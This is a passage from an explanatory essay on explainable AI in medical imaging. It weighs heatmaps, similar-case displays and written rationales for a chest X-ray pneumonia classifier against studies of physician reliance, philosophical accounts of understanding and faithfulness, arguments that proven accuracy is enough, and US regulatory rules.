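An example-based explanation retrieves the stored films closest to the patient's in the network's representation, along with their confirmed diagnoses. The physician sees films of real patients rather than generated images. If four of the five nearest films came from patients with heart failure, she has a reason to doubt the pneumonia score without having to interpret a heatmap's colours. But the distance doesn't show what the films have in common. The network may have grouped them by a breathing tube or a marker, and she would have to notice that herself.

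In an experiment published in Radiology in 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues randomly assigned 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to one of two types of explanation for simulated advice on eight chest X-rays. Local explanations put boxes around the important areas of the patient's X-ray. Global explanations showed the X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. For each physician, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

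| | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Local explanation (boxes) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global explanation (typical example) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw the boxes did significantly better when the advice was right. They did slightly worse when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. They also agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was right, which Prinster and colleagues describe as reliance without verification. The physicians did not rate either explanation as more useful than the other, so they were probably unaware of the effect.

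The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind helped. Radiologists made the boxes and chose the examples by hand, so the results concern the form of an explanation. A real network's boxes would often be less accurate. A single typical example of the suggested diagnosis is a weak version of a similar-case explanation, because it can't show the physician that patients with similar films had a different condition.

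### Showing evidence for and against

Federico Cabitza and colleagues have tried designs that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. According to Ud Din and colleagues, one shows similar cases instead of a heatmap. In a test with 16 readers, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a significant gain that was clearest among specialists. Another, which they call "judicial", gives arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ten clinicians were more accurate with it than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the advice was right.

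These are the review's two favourable safety results, and they come from one research group and at most 26 readers. They justify a larger trial, but they are not enough to justify a hospital buying the system. A reasonable explanation for the results is that a physician who reads an argument against pneumonia has something to check on the film before she agrees.

Such a design could help even if neither argument reflects what the classifier used. The arguments are about the patient, so the physician can compare them with the film and the symptoms.

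### Reasons in sentences

A written rationale is the easiest explanation for a physician to read and may well be the easiest to believe. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students advice on 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They saw 20 X-rays in each of four ways: with the advice alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap added, with a written rationale added, or with both added. The advice was right 70% of the time.

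The rationales led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful of the explanations. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the advice was wrong, correct explanations made participants more likely to agree with it. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung and supported this with an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly for correctness.

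The way the system writes its rationales gives little assurance that they are faithful. An image network produces a grid of features, and the classifier uses them to predict a finding. A language network then writes a sentence based on the same features and the predicted finding. Kayser and colleagues trained it on sentences from hospital radiology reports, so it learned what radiologists write about such findings. If the 0.84 came from a marker in the corner, the rationale would almost certainly not mention the marker, because radiologists don't cite markers as evidence of pneumonia.

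An engineer could test this by giving the language network the opposite finding for the same film. If it writes an equally confident reason, its sentences mainly follow the label. She could also cover the patch that a sentence mentions and run the classifier again. If the output doesn't change, the patch was probably not the reason. If the output falls, the patch may matter, but the sentence could still omit the marker.

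More recent work has tested large language models that advise radiologists and explain their advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanation formats in an experiment. Radiologists were most accurate, and better at judging when to rely on the model, when it set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step text may help because radiologists can check each statement against the image. This is useful for deciding about the patient, but it doesn't show whether the model reached its answer by those steps.

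## Deciding whether the expert has gained understanding

An explanation can improve a physician's decisions even if she understands the network no better than before, so researchers who want to test for understanding first have to define it. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez warns that without a definition the search for explanations has no clear goal. Páez looked for one in philosophy, where people have long debated whether simplified or even false accounts can help people understand the world.

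### What there is to understand

A physician who receives the 0.84 might want to understand several different things:

| What she understands | A question she could then answer |
|---|---|
| Why one output occurred | Would this film have scored high without the patch in the lower lung? |
| The network as a whole | How do the features it responds to combine, and where does it go wrong? |
| How the network behaves | What will it return for the next film? |
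| The disease | Why does an infected lung look cloudy on an X-ray? |

In philosophy, objectual understanding is a grasp of a whole system, including how its parts depend on one another. Functional understanding is knowing what something does or is for, without knowing how it works. In an example Páez takes from psychology, a person can know that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it to wake her, without knowing anything about the circuit that drives the buzzer.

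Understanding why an output occurred takes more than knowing a reason for it. Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. That person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't really understand the warming, because they can't say what a massive volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. Similarly, a physician may know that the patch raised the score but not know what would happen if the patch were smaller, higher in the lung, or on a child's film. To answer such questions, she needs to know something about the network beyond this one film. Páez concludes that understanding an output requires some objectual understanding of the model.

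Predicting a network's answers can be much easier than understanding how it computes them. In the Michigan experiment, a clinician who noticed how the biased model treated patients over 80 could have predicted its answers for them without knowing anything about its layers. Understanding the disease is a separate matter, since an expert can't learn about lungs by studying a network that relies on hospital markers.

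### The rationalization objection

Rudin's argument that post-hoc explanations must be wrong concerns the explanations themselves. Boris Babic and colleagues, writing in Science in 2021, were more concerned with the effect on users. As Hatherley and colleagues report, they called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that provides only "ersatz" understanding. A rationalization, they argued, can satisfy a user's wish to examine the black box critically without helping her understand it. Philosophers call this the rationalization objection. Combined with Rudin's argument, it goes roughly like this:

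1. A post-hoc explanation works differently from the black box.
2. If it matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. So in some cases it doesn't match.
3. An explanation that works differently and sometimes doesn't match gives reasons other than the ones that produced the output.
4. A user who accepts such reasons gains little understanding of the black box, though she may feel that she has gained a lot.
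5. Post-hoc explanations therefore provide the appearance of understanding and little more.

Babic and Cohen (2023) describe the algorithms behind these explanations as "insincere-by-design". Hatherley and colleagues illustrate the problem with insincere reasons using a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about how it would affect the manager's own role. The company may well be short of money, which would make the stated reason a good one, but raising the money would not change the manager's answer. Likewise, a physician can't plan around a reason that did not produce the score.

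Hatherley and colleagues mention the randomization tests as apparent support for the objection. But some methods passed those tests, so the results are evidence against particular methods rather than all post-hoc explanations.

### From incomplete to wrong

If a surrogate gives the same output as the network for every film, the hospital could use the surrogate and drop the network, which is close to what Rudin proposes. If their outputs differ for some films, the surrogate may still match the network on the film the physician is looking at.

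Suppose LIME's formula stays within 0.05 of the network's output on all slightly altered copies of the patient's film, but is far off on films from another hospital. The formula is then accurate for small changes to this film, but a physician who doesn't know about that restriction may still draw false conclusions from the formula.

Premise 3 has a similar flaw. LIME's formula doesn't work the way the network does, but if clearing the patch would lower the output, a formula that gives the patch a high score has identified a real reason.

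A surrogate as simple as a short rule could also reproduce all of a network's outputs through different steps, just as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 give the same result for every x but calculate it differently. Rudin writes that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", which is right about the outputs but need not be right about the steps. This helps defenders of surrogates only a little, because a perfect match in outputs wouldn't show how the network produced them.

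Rudin's argument therefore shows that any surrogate simpler than every model that could replace the network has limits, but not that every post-hoc explanation is false. Whoever supplies such a surrogate should find out what its limits are. The coloured overlays on physicians' screens usually appear without a description of their limits.

### Whether the argument reaches gradients

The first two premises do not hold for the plain gradient. Software computes each slope from the network's own weights, so no second model is involved. A slope alone also gives no prediction for a different film, so it cannot conflict with the network's output for that film.

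The premises apply again once somebody extends the slope to make a prediction, which turns it into a surrogate. Suppose the score behind the 0.84, which is 1.66, rises by 0.02 when the patch becomes denser by 0.01. The patch has a density of 0.6, and the physician wants to know what would happen without it. If she extends the slope in a straight line, she would expect the score to fall by 1.2 to 0.46, which corresponds to an output of about 0.61. If an engineer then clears the patch and the network returns 0.20, her prediction was badly wrong even though the slope was exact.

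Some gradient-based methods can mislead an expert even when the software works correctly. For example, Grad-CAM's heatmap for a pneumonia diagnosis leaves out evidence against pneumonia, so a physician who takes it for all the evidence the network used is mistaken.

Exact results can also mislead through what they leave out. Sullivan (2024) makes this point in *SIDEs* about counterfactual explanations, which proponents say can't be false because they come from the black box itself. Sullivan replies that the method still has to select a few altered inputs from a great many, so it relies on some idea of which ones are relevant. A gradient heatmap likewise treats tiny changes to single pixels as the relevant ones, but a physician is more likely to care what would happen if the whole patch disappeared.

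Another of Rudin's complaints fits gradients better. Hatherley and colleagues quote her as saying that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". This criticism would be fair even if a heatmap were perfectly faithful.

### Understanding through false accounts

Premise 4 assumes that a partly false account can't provide much understanding. Philosophers use the term "factivity" for the requirement that an explanation be true, and some examples support it. In one that Páez takes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring, clearly doesn't understand why it burned down.

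Páez responds with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's theory to investigate why a bridge collapsed. The theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. A subway map also misrepresents distances and the positions of tunnels, which makes the network easier to understand.

The homeowner is wrong about the cause, while the errors in Newton's theory are far too small to matter for a bridge. Páez adopts Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for models whose inaccuracies don't matter for their purpose. He requires a model meant to explain a black box to fit it closely enough, come with clear information about its limitations, and take a form that its intended users can understand. A heatmap that colours the patch when the marker produced the score is more like the story about the vandals, because it shows the wrong cause.

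Will Fleisher took the comparison with science further in 2022, in an argument that Sullivan later examined. He compares post-hoc explanations to idealizations, which are deliberate distortions in a model or explanation that serve understanding. A standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, with R as a constant. It treats the molecules as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the result, and ignoring the interactions makes the important relationships easier to see.

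Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions are useful in the same way. On a chest X-ray, LIME's formula adds up the effects of separate patches as if they never interacted, which keeps it short enough to read. A score of zero means that a patch makes no important difference. Because the formula covers only films similar to the original, it also isolates one pattern among the many in the network. If Fleisher is right, premise 4 is false, because an explanation can work differently from the network, sometimes give a different output, and still provide significant understanding.

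This is a good reply to the claim that post-hoc explanations can never provide understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation does. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down because they have measured real gases. An engineer could find out where LIME's formula breaks down by running the network on more films. That is much easier than experimenting on gases, but someone still has to do it. Fleisher concedes that current methods may often lack such support, because they disagree with one another and people can manipulate them.

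### Telling an idealization from a deception

Sullivan agrees that falsehood is not the problem in itself, and asks what separates a successful idealization from a deceptive one. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution built by RIVM, the Dutch health institute. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. The assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers had to drop it. The gas law ignores interactions between molecules, which make almost no difference to the pressure of a thin, hot gas, but the 5-kilometre limit changed the answer to who was polluting.

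Sullivan tests explanations against the philosopher Michael Strevens's theory, which says that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference. She turns it into rules that researchers could check. Let b be the black box and e the model that explains it:

- The mapping rule requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- The elimination rule requires b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is all the input's features and Y is any selection of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
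- A weaker version of either rule requires only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail the mapping rule. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box at most about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no direct test of the elimination rule, but she infers that the methods don't reliably satisfy it because Dylan Slack and colleagues hid a classifier's most important feature from both. Slack's team built classifiers specifically to fool these methods, so their experiments don't show how often the methods fail on ordinary networks. Sullivan describes her evaluation as qualitative, and it is better evidence that the methods carry a serious risk of failure than that they fail in every case.

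An engineer could apply the elimination rule to a single film. If the film has eight patches and the explanation marks three as important, there are 31 ways to hide one or more of the other five. The network should give the same classification each time. As in the deletion test, the result may depend on what the software puts in place of the hidden patches. Under the rule as written, an explanation that marks all eight patches as important passes automatically, because it leaves nothing to hide. The engineer should therefore also hide the marked patches and check that the classification changes.

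Sullivan also requires that the explanation suit its purpose and that users know that purpose. Some counterfactual explanations are meant to show people how to get a different result, for example by paying off a debt to qualify for a loan. They may leave out a decisive factor that the applicant can't change, such as gender. This omission is acceptable in advice, but the explanation is deceptive if the applicant takes it for the reason behind the decision. An explanation of a medical risk model that listed only treatable factors could also hide the model's dependence on age.

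As one remedy, Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, as chemists use two models of molecules with incompatible assumptions. Each method could then be useful without capturing everything. But researchers would need a rule for combining conflicting explanations, and she acknowledges that several at once may confuse users, so the approach may be practical only for engineers auditing a model. The debate about idealized models continues in philosophy journals, for example in Knoks and Raleigh's *Skepticism about Post-hoc Explainability and Idealized Models* (2025).

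### Predicting what the network will do

Hatherley and colleagues offer a more modest defense of post-hoc explanations, arguing that an explanation can improve a physician's functional understanding even if it doesn't replicate the network's reasoning. They cite a 2021 study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. In their view, a physician who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its outputs.

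An advantage of this defence is that researchers can test it by asking physicians to predict the network's outputs and then running the network to check. Functional understanding may also be all that a physician needs, since knowing that a model responds to age is reason enough to disregard the model.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite Senoner's experiments, in which heatmaps improved experts' accuracy. Those results are evidence of better decisions, but something other than understanding can cause decisions to improve.

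Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez in their support, but he considers functional understanding too limited a goal. He compares settling for it to trusting an oracle. One of his reasons is that patterns in past data may not hold in future data. For example, a physician who has seen the network label 200 films of cloudy lungs as pneumonia may predict its answers well until the hospital buys a scanner that prints a new marker. Páez also argues that people who know only how accurate a model has been can't decide who is to blame when it causes harm.

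The worry about future data is serious if researchers test physicians' predictions only on familiar kinds of film, but they could also include films with tubes, new markers or unusual positions. If a physician predicted the network's answers to those as well, it would be hard to say what else she needed to understand about the network to treat patients. An engineer who had to repair the network would still need to know how it works.

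### From the network to the disease

Scientists often explain a network hoping to learn about the phenomenon it models. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for this practice using the idea of "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation may simplify as long as scientists acknowledge its limits and test its implications. Oh replies to Rudin that transparent models also simplify, though they simplify the world instead of a network, so simplifying can't by itself disqualify an explanation. That is fair, but a post-hoc explanation adds a second source of error, because it may misdescribe a network that may itself be wrong about the disease.

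Oh's main example is a 2024 study by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who used networks to study type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Research on this disease has concentrated on beta cells, which produce insulin, but the best network focused on other cell types and nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to measure how far the pancreas's clusters of hormone-producing cells were from fat cells. These distances were significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

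The measurements are evidence about the tissue, and they would be just as good if the heatmaps had been unfaithful or the hypothesis had come from a pathologist's hunch. The study is therefore a good example of explanations suggesting a hypothesis, but the measurements are what support it. Oh acknowledges relying on a single case study and lacking measurable criteria for when an explanation's limits are tight enough.

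Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set a firmer limit on what scientists can conclude. They represent the situation as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Scientists can check the model's predictions against what happens, and the explanation against the model. Neither check shows whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin argue that this would be true even if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

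If a hospital attached heart-monitor wires to every pneumonia patient and to nobody else, a network could detect pneumonia there without error from the wires alone, and a perfectly faithful heatmap would highlight them. Scientists who concluded that the wires were part of the disease would be wrong, and they could discover this only by using knowledge from outside the network and the heatmap.

Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can support hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work, provided there is outside evidence or a way to test them. Their conclusion is convincing for claims about the causes of disease, but it matters less to a physician who already knows why pneumonia makes a lung cloudy and wants to know whether her patient has it.

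### One heatmap under each test

Suppose a gradient heatmap for the film that scored 0.84 colours a patch in the lower lung and nothing else. The software has computed the slopes correctly. The hospital treats any output above 0.5 as pneumonia, and an engineer has run the network on altered copies of the film:

| Film | Output |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 |
| Corner marker covered | 0.78 |
| Patch cleared | 0.71 |
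| Marker covered and patch cleared | 0.12 |

Either the patch or the marker is enough for the network to report pneumonia. Hiding any other uncoloured areas, with or without the marker, doesn't change the classification. The accounts then lead to different verdicts:

| Account | Test | Verdict on the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | Match everything the network computes | Fails |
| Babic and colleagues | Give the actual reasons for the output | Fails if the physician takes the patch for the whole reason |
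| Páez | Give some grasp of how the network works | Fails, because it links inputs to outputs and no more |
| Fleisher | Simplify, flag what makes no difference, isolate a real pattern | Passes for very small changes to this film |
| Sullivan | Leave the classification unchanged when uncoloured areas are hidden | Passes |
| Sullivan | Make the limits clear to the user | Fails if the physician sees only the colours |
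| Hatherley and colleagues | Help the physician predict the network | Depends on what she would have predicted without it |
| Oh | State the limits and test what follows | Acceptable only as a hypothesis to check |
| Oh and Jin | Have outside evidence for claims about the disease | Shows nothing about pneumonia by itself |

Almost any heatmap would fail Rudin's and Páez's tests, so those tests are of little use to a hospital choosing between two heatmap methods. The tests based on Fleisher's, Sullivan's and Hatherley's accounts depend on facts that an engineer or researcher can establish for each method.

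The heatmap omits the marker but still passes the elimination test, because the patch alone keeps the output above 0.5. A physician would probably conclude that the network classified the film as pneumonia because of the patch and would otherwise have classified it as clear. That is false, but the engineer discovers this only by running a separate test with the patch hidden, where the output is still 0.71.

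With the heatmap, the physician would probably predict that the network still reports pneumonia when only the marker is covered, but not when the patch is cleared, with or without the marker covered. She would be right about two of the three altered films. However, a physician who had never seen the heatmap and assumed that the network relies on the lungs would make the same predictions, so on these films the heatmap has added nothing to the first physician's functional understanding.

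The favourable result on Fleisher's test holds only for very small changes, and recovery from pneumonia is a large change. Suppose the patient takes antibiotics, the patch clears, and a follow-up film with the same marker scores 0.71. A physician who remembers the heatmap may think the network has detected a remaining infection, and may prescribe more antibiotics to a patient who has recovered.

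## Deciding whether proven accuracy is enough without an explanation

A misleading heatmap can leave a physician worse off than no heatmap. Some philosophers and medical researchers therefore think hospitals should ask for proof that classifiers like the pneumonia network are accurate enough, instead of asking for explanations.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019, drawing on the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know the relevant causes well. Knowledge of what causes disease is much patchier, so doctors often have good evidence that a treatment works but no good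 account of why.

London adds that doctors have harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London argues that if an opaque classifier finds more disease than a simple one, a blanket preference for the simple one is a "lethal prejudice".

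London also discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients, so Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate transparent model that they could correct. But the network's prediction was right, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. London concludes that the network could predict deaths under usual care, but doctors could not use it to decide who needed that care. He argues that people should use a model only for the task on which they have tested it. This is sound advice, but an accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem, and somebody first had to notice that the network rated patients with asthma as lower risk.

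### Trusting a process shown to be reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that explanation methods only move the problem, since the physician can't inspect the procedure behind a heatmap either. They propose computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek originally developed the idea for computer simulations, with four kinds of evidence that a process is reliable:

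- Verification and validation compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how somebody built it.
- A track record shows where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
- Experts contribute their own judgement of the system and its results.

The argument against explanations is weaker than it seems. If evidence of reliability can justify trust in an opaque network, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation procedure, such as one that has repeatedly highlighted planted markers that a network uses but not those it ignores. Durán and Jongsma partly concede this. They suggest transparency as a further sign of reliability and even call it necessary, but they also say their approach does not require it.

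Durán and Jongsma don't think a trustworthy result is enough to decide what a physician should do. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. One physician might give antibiotics at once as a precaution, while another waits for symptoms to avoid the side effects. Both believe the system, but they weigh the risks differently. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also discuss the difference between believing a result and being justified in acting on it. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

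### What would count as proof

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that thorough validation more directly achieves what people want from explanations. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), the three accept that explanations can help describe a system in general but reject them for individual patients, because users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition.

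The three proposals would accept different evidence:

| | Evidence of reliability | Role left for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| London | Tests of the exact task on several varied data sets, a trial against usual care, regular audits | No general requirement |
| Durán and Jongsma | Validation, robustness, track record, experts' judgement | One more sign of reliability |
| Ghassemi and colleagues | Validation on patients from the original hospitals and from elsewhere | Describing and auditing the system as a whole |

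London's standard is the most demanding. The trial would have to measure outcomes that matter to patients, and developers would have to state the approved uses, as drug makers do, and find the conditions under which accuracy drops. A good score on films not used in training would be only a first step.

Many medical classifiers have not passed even the second step. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 review, found that researchers rarely tested systems on data from elsewhere. It also warns that a model could stay accurate in a new setting while relying on different features. Afroogh and colleagues, who include Ghassemi, want scientific communities to agree on protocols for certifying performance, so that developers do not choose their own tests.

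### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can ask for both. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors later treat. An explanation that shows a model relying on something clinically absurd could rule the model out before anyone pays for a trial.

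They also reject the analogy with drugs. They think a classifier may be more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because the operator has to know how it can fail. And when nobody knows why a treatment works, they think the reason still needs to be found, so they don't accept such treatments as an example to follow.

An aspirin tablet also contains the same molecule in every hospital, while the pneumonia network's input changes with the scanner, the exposure and the patient's position. Vendors also update networks, and evidence about one version may not hold for the next. These differences weaken the analogy but don't refute London's argument, since London calls for regular audits largely because of such changes.

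Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations of images are especially hard to use, because a coloured area doesn't show what the network responded to there. But if a method singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. Their defence of explanations is therefore stronger for models that use patient records than for the pneumonia network.

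### What people can report about their own judgements

Defenders of opaque classifiers often add that human experts are opaque too. Much of the evidence goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

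In another study, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then did tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

People also credited factors that had no effect. Nearly all the students who read a passage from a novel that included a description of a messy crib said the description had increased the passage's emotional impact. Students who read the passage without the description reported the same impact, but predicted that the description would have increased it. Nisbett and Wilson infer that people often explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly cause them, as an outsider would. Such explanations are faithful only when the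 plausible cause is also the real one.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The shoppers may also have been partly right. If they compared the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair they examined, position mattered only through the order of comparison. Later critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some related studies used unsuitable statistics. A reanalysis of one of these studies found clear evidence that people had some access to the causes of their judgements. Other researchers found that people forgot or invented a good deal when they reconstructed their thinking afterwards, and recommended checking such reports against other evidence.

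None of the shoppers or students was an expert making a professional judgement. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately what influenced them when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause. A radiologist who has learned to look for hazy patches may well meet that condition when she says that a patch decided her diagnosis. She is less likely to report that the referring doctor's note made her expect pneumonia.

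### Whether algorithms face a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics ask more of algorithms than of people. Nobody asks a judge to describe what happened in her brain, for example, but in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli's team favour a right to explanation, but they think the explanation should be a short statement of the main reasons, like those people give one another.

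In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument, which he reduces to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. The second premise is open to doubt, because the opacity of radiologists might be a reason to want better explanations from them too. Hospitals can also choose a different kind of software, while all the radiologists they could hire have the same kind of brain.

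The double standard may partly rest on a misconception. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think opaque algorithms bother people more than human decision-makers do because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. This may explain the attitude, but it doesn't settle whether the attitude is justified. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard for two kinds of situation.

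Unlike the pneumonia network and its heatmap, a radiologist can answer follow-up questions. A physician who doubts her report can phone her and ask whether the patch could be a blood vessel, or whether she would say the same about a patient without a fever. Her answers may be poor evidence of how she reached her judgement, but they are claims about the film and the disease, and the physician can check them.

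Physicians and radiologists also have similar training, so a physician can more easily anticipate a radiologist's mistakes. A radiologist may overlook a small nodule behind the heart, but she won't diagnose COVID-19 from the letter marking the patient's left side, as a network might. Experience with colleagues therefore gives a physician little idea of when a network is likely to fail.

Finally, radiologists answer for their mistakes. Durán and Jongsma reply that physicians already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they can't fully explain, and could do the same with a classifier. That is a reasonable answer to who should take the blame. But the prospect of blame also gives a radiologist a reason to hesitate over a doubtful film. Blame can't make a network cautious, so the manufacturer and the hospital have to provide the caution. Hatherley and colleagues recommend what Mark Theunissen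 and Jacob Browning call "institutional explanations", which physicians can use without understanding the network's weights. These cover who designed the system, how the designers tried to avoid bias and how they worked with clinicians.

### When the physician and the network disagree

Accuracy figures are least helpful when the physician and the network give different answers. Suppose both judge 1,000 films as pneumonia or not, and each is right about 900. Most are ordinary films, but 100 come from a portable machine at the bedside. In this made-up example, the network does badly on those:

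| | Ordinary films | Bedside films | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of films | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Network right | 846 (94%) | 54 (54%) | 900 (90%) |
| Physician right | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Only the network right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Only the physician right | 49 | 41 | 90 |

When the network and the physician disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Over all films, each is right in 90 disagreements, so she has no reason, based on the overall figures, to follow either. But the network is right in 85 of the 134 disagreements on ordinary films, and the physician is right in 41 of the 46 on bedside films. If she follows the network on ordinary films and her own judgment on bedside films, she will be right about 936 films.

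The even split over all films is no accident. Films that both get right add equally to both scores, so for any group of N films

only network right − only physician right = N · (network's accuracy − physician's accuracy)

Accuracy within a group therefore shows which of the two is right more often when they disagree, but not how much more often, because that depends on the number of disagreements.

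Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that once AI systems are more accurate than practitioners, practitioners will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with those of the AI. The example shows why this can't be a rule for every patient. If the network improved enough to classify 866 ordinary films correctly, it would be more accurate than the physician overall, at 92%, but the physician would still do much better on bedside films.

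She can discover this from accuracy figures for each type of film, without a heatmap. But somebody first has to think of separating the bedside films, and figures for small groups are uncertain. With 54 correct answers out of 100, the network's true accuracy on bedside films could easily be from 44% to 64%. Few hospitals would have enough bedside films of children with a previous lung operation to calculate a useful figure.

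The physician's reason for disagreeing affects which accuracy figure is relevant. If she doubts the 0.84 because the patient has no fever, she needs to know how accurate the network is for patients without a fever whose films score about 0.84, and there is probably no published figure for that group. A hospital could record the final diagnosis whenever a physician overrules the network, and learn over time in which kinds of disagreement the physician is usually right. A faithful explanation could help sooner, for example by showing that the network relied on a breathing tube in this film. But in the experiments with faulty classifiers, heatmaps did little to help clinicians draw such conclusions.

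When the physician and the network disagree, she may not have to follow either verdict. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, object to arguments that assume clinicians who use AI rely on it alone. In the example, the physician and the network agree on 820 films and are both wrong about only 10 of them. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to order another test, even if nobody can explain the network's answer, but only if the two seldom make the same mistakes.

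### After the hospital buys a new scanner

Earlier accuracy figures may not apply to a new scanner. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

A hospital can measure accuracy again, but that takes time. Suppose the network's error rate doubles from 10% to 20% with the new scanner, and the hospital raises an alarm if it finds at least 16 errors in 100 films. It would detect the change about 87% of the time, with about a 4% chance of a false alarm if the error rate had not changed. But it would need confirmed diagnoses for 100 films, and by then the network would have misclassified about 20 patients. In the meantime, physicians could report anything odd in the explanations, a kind of monitoring that Cinà and colleagues favour. An engineer could also run the network on films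 of the same patients from both scanners before the hospital relies on the new one.

### What American and European rules ask for

US law doesn't require every medical classifier to come with an explanation. The rule people often cite is an exemption that Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2016. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance recommends giving users a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation.

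The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images. The pneumonia network therefore counts as a medical device however well its output is explained, and its manufacturer has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective. A program that recommends antibiotics from symptoms and medical history could qualify if a physician can review the reasons for its recommendations.

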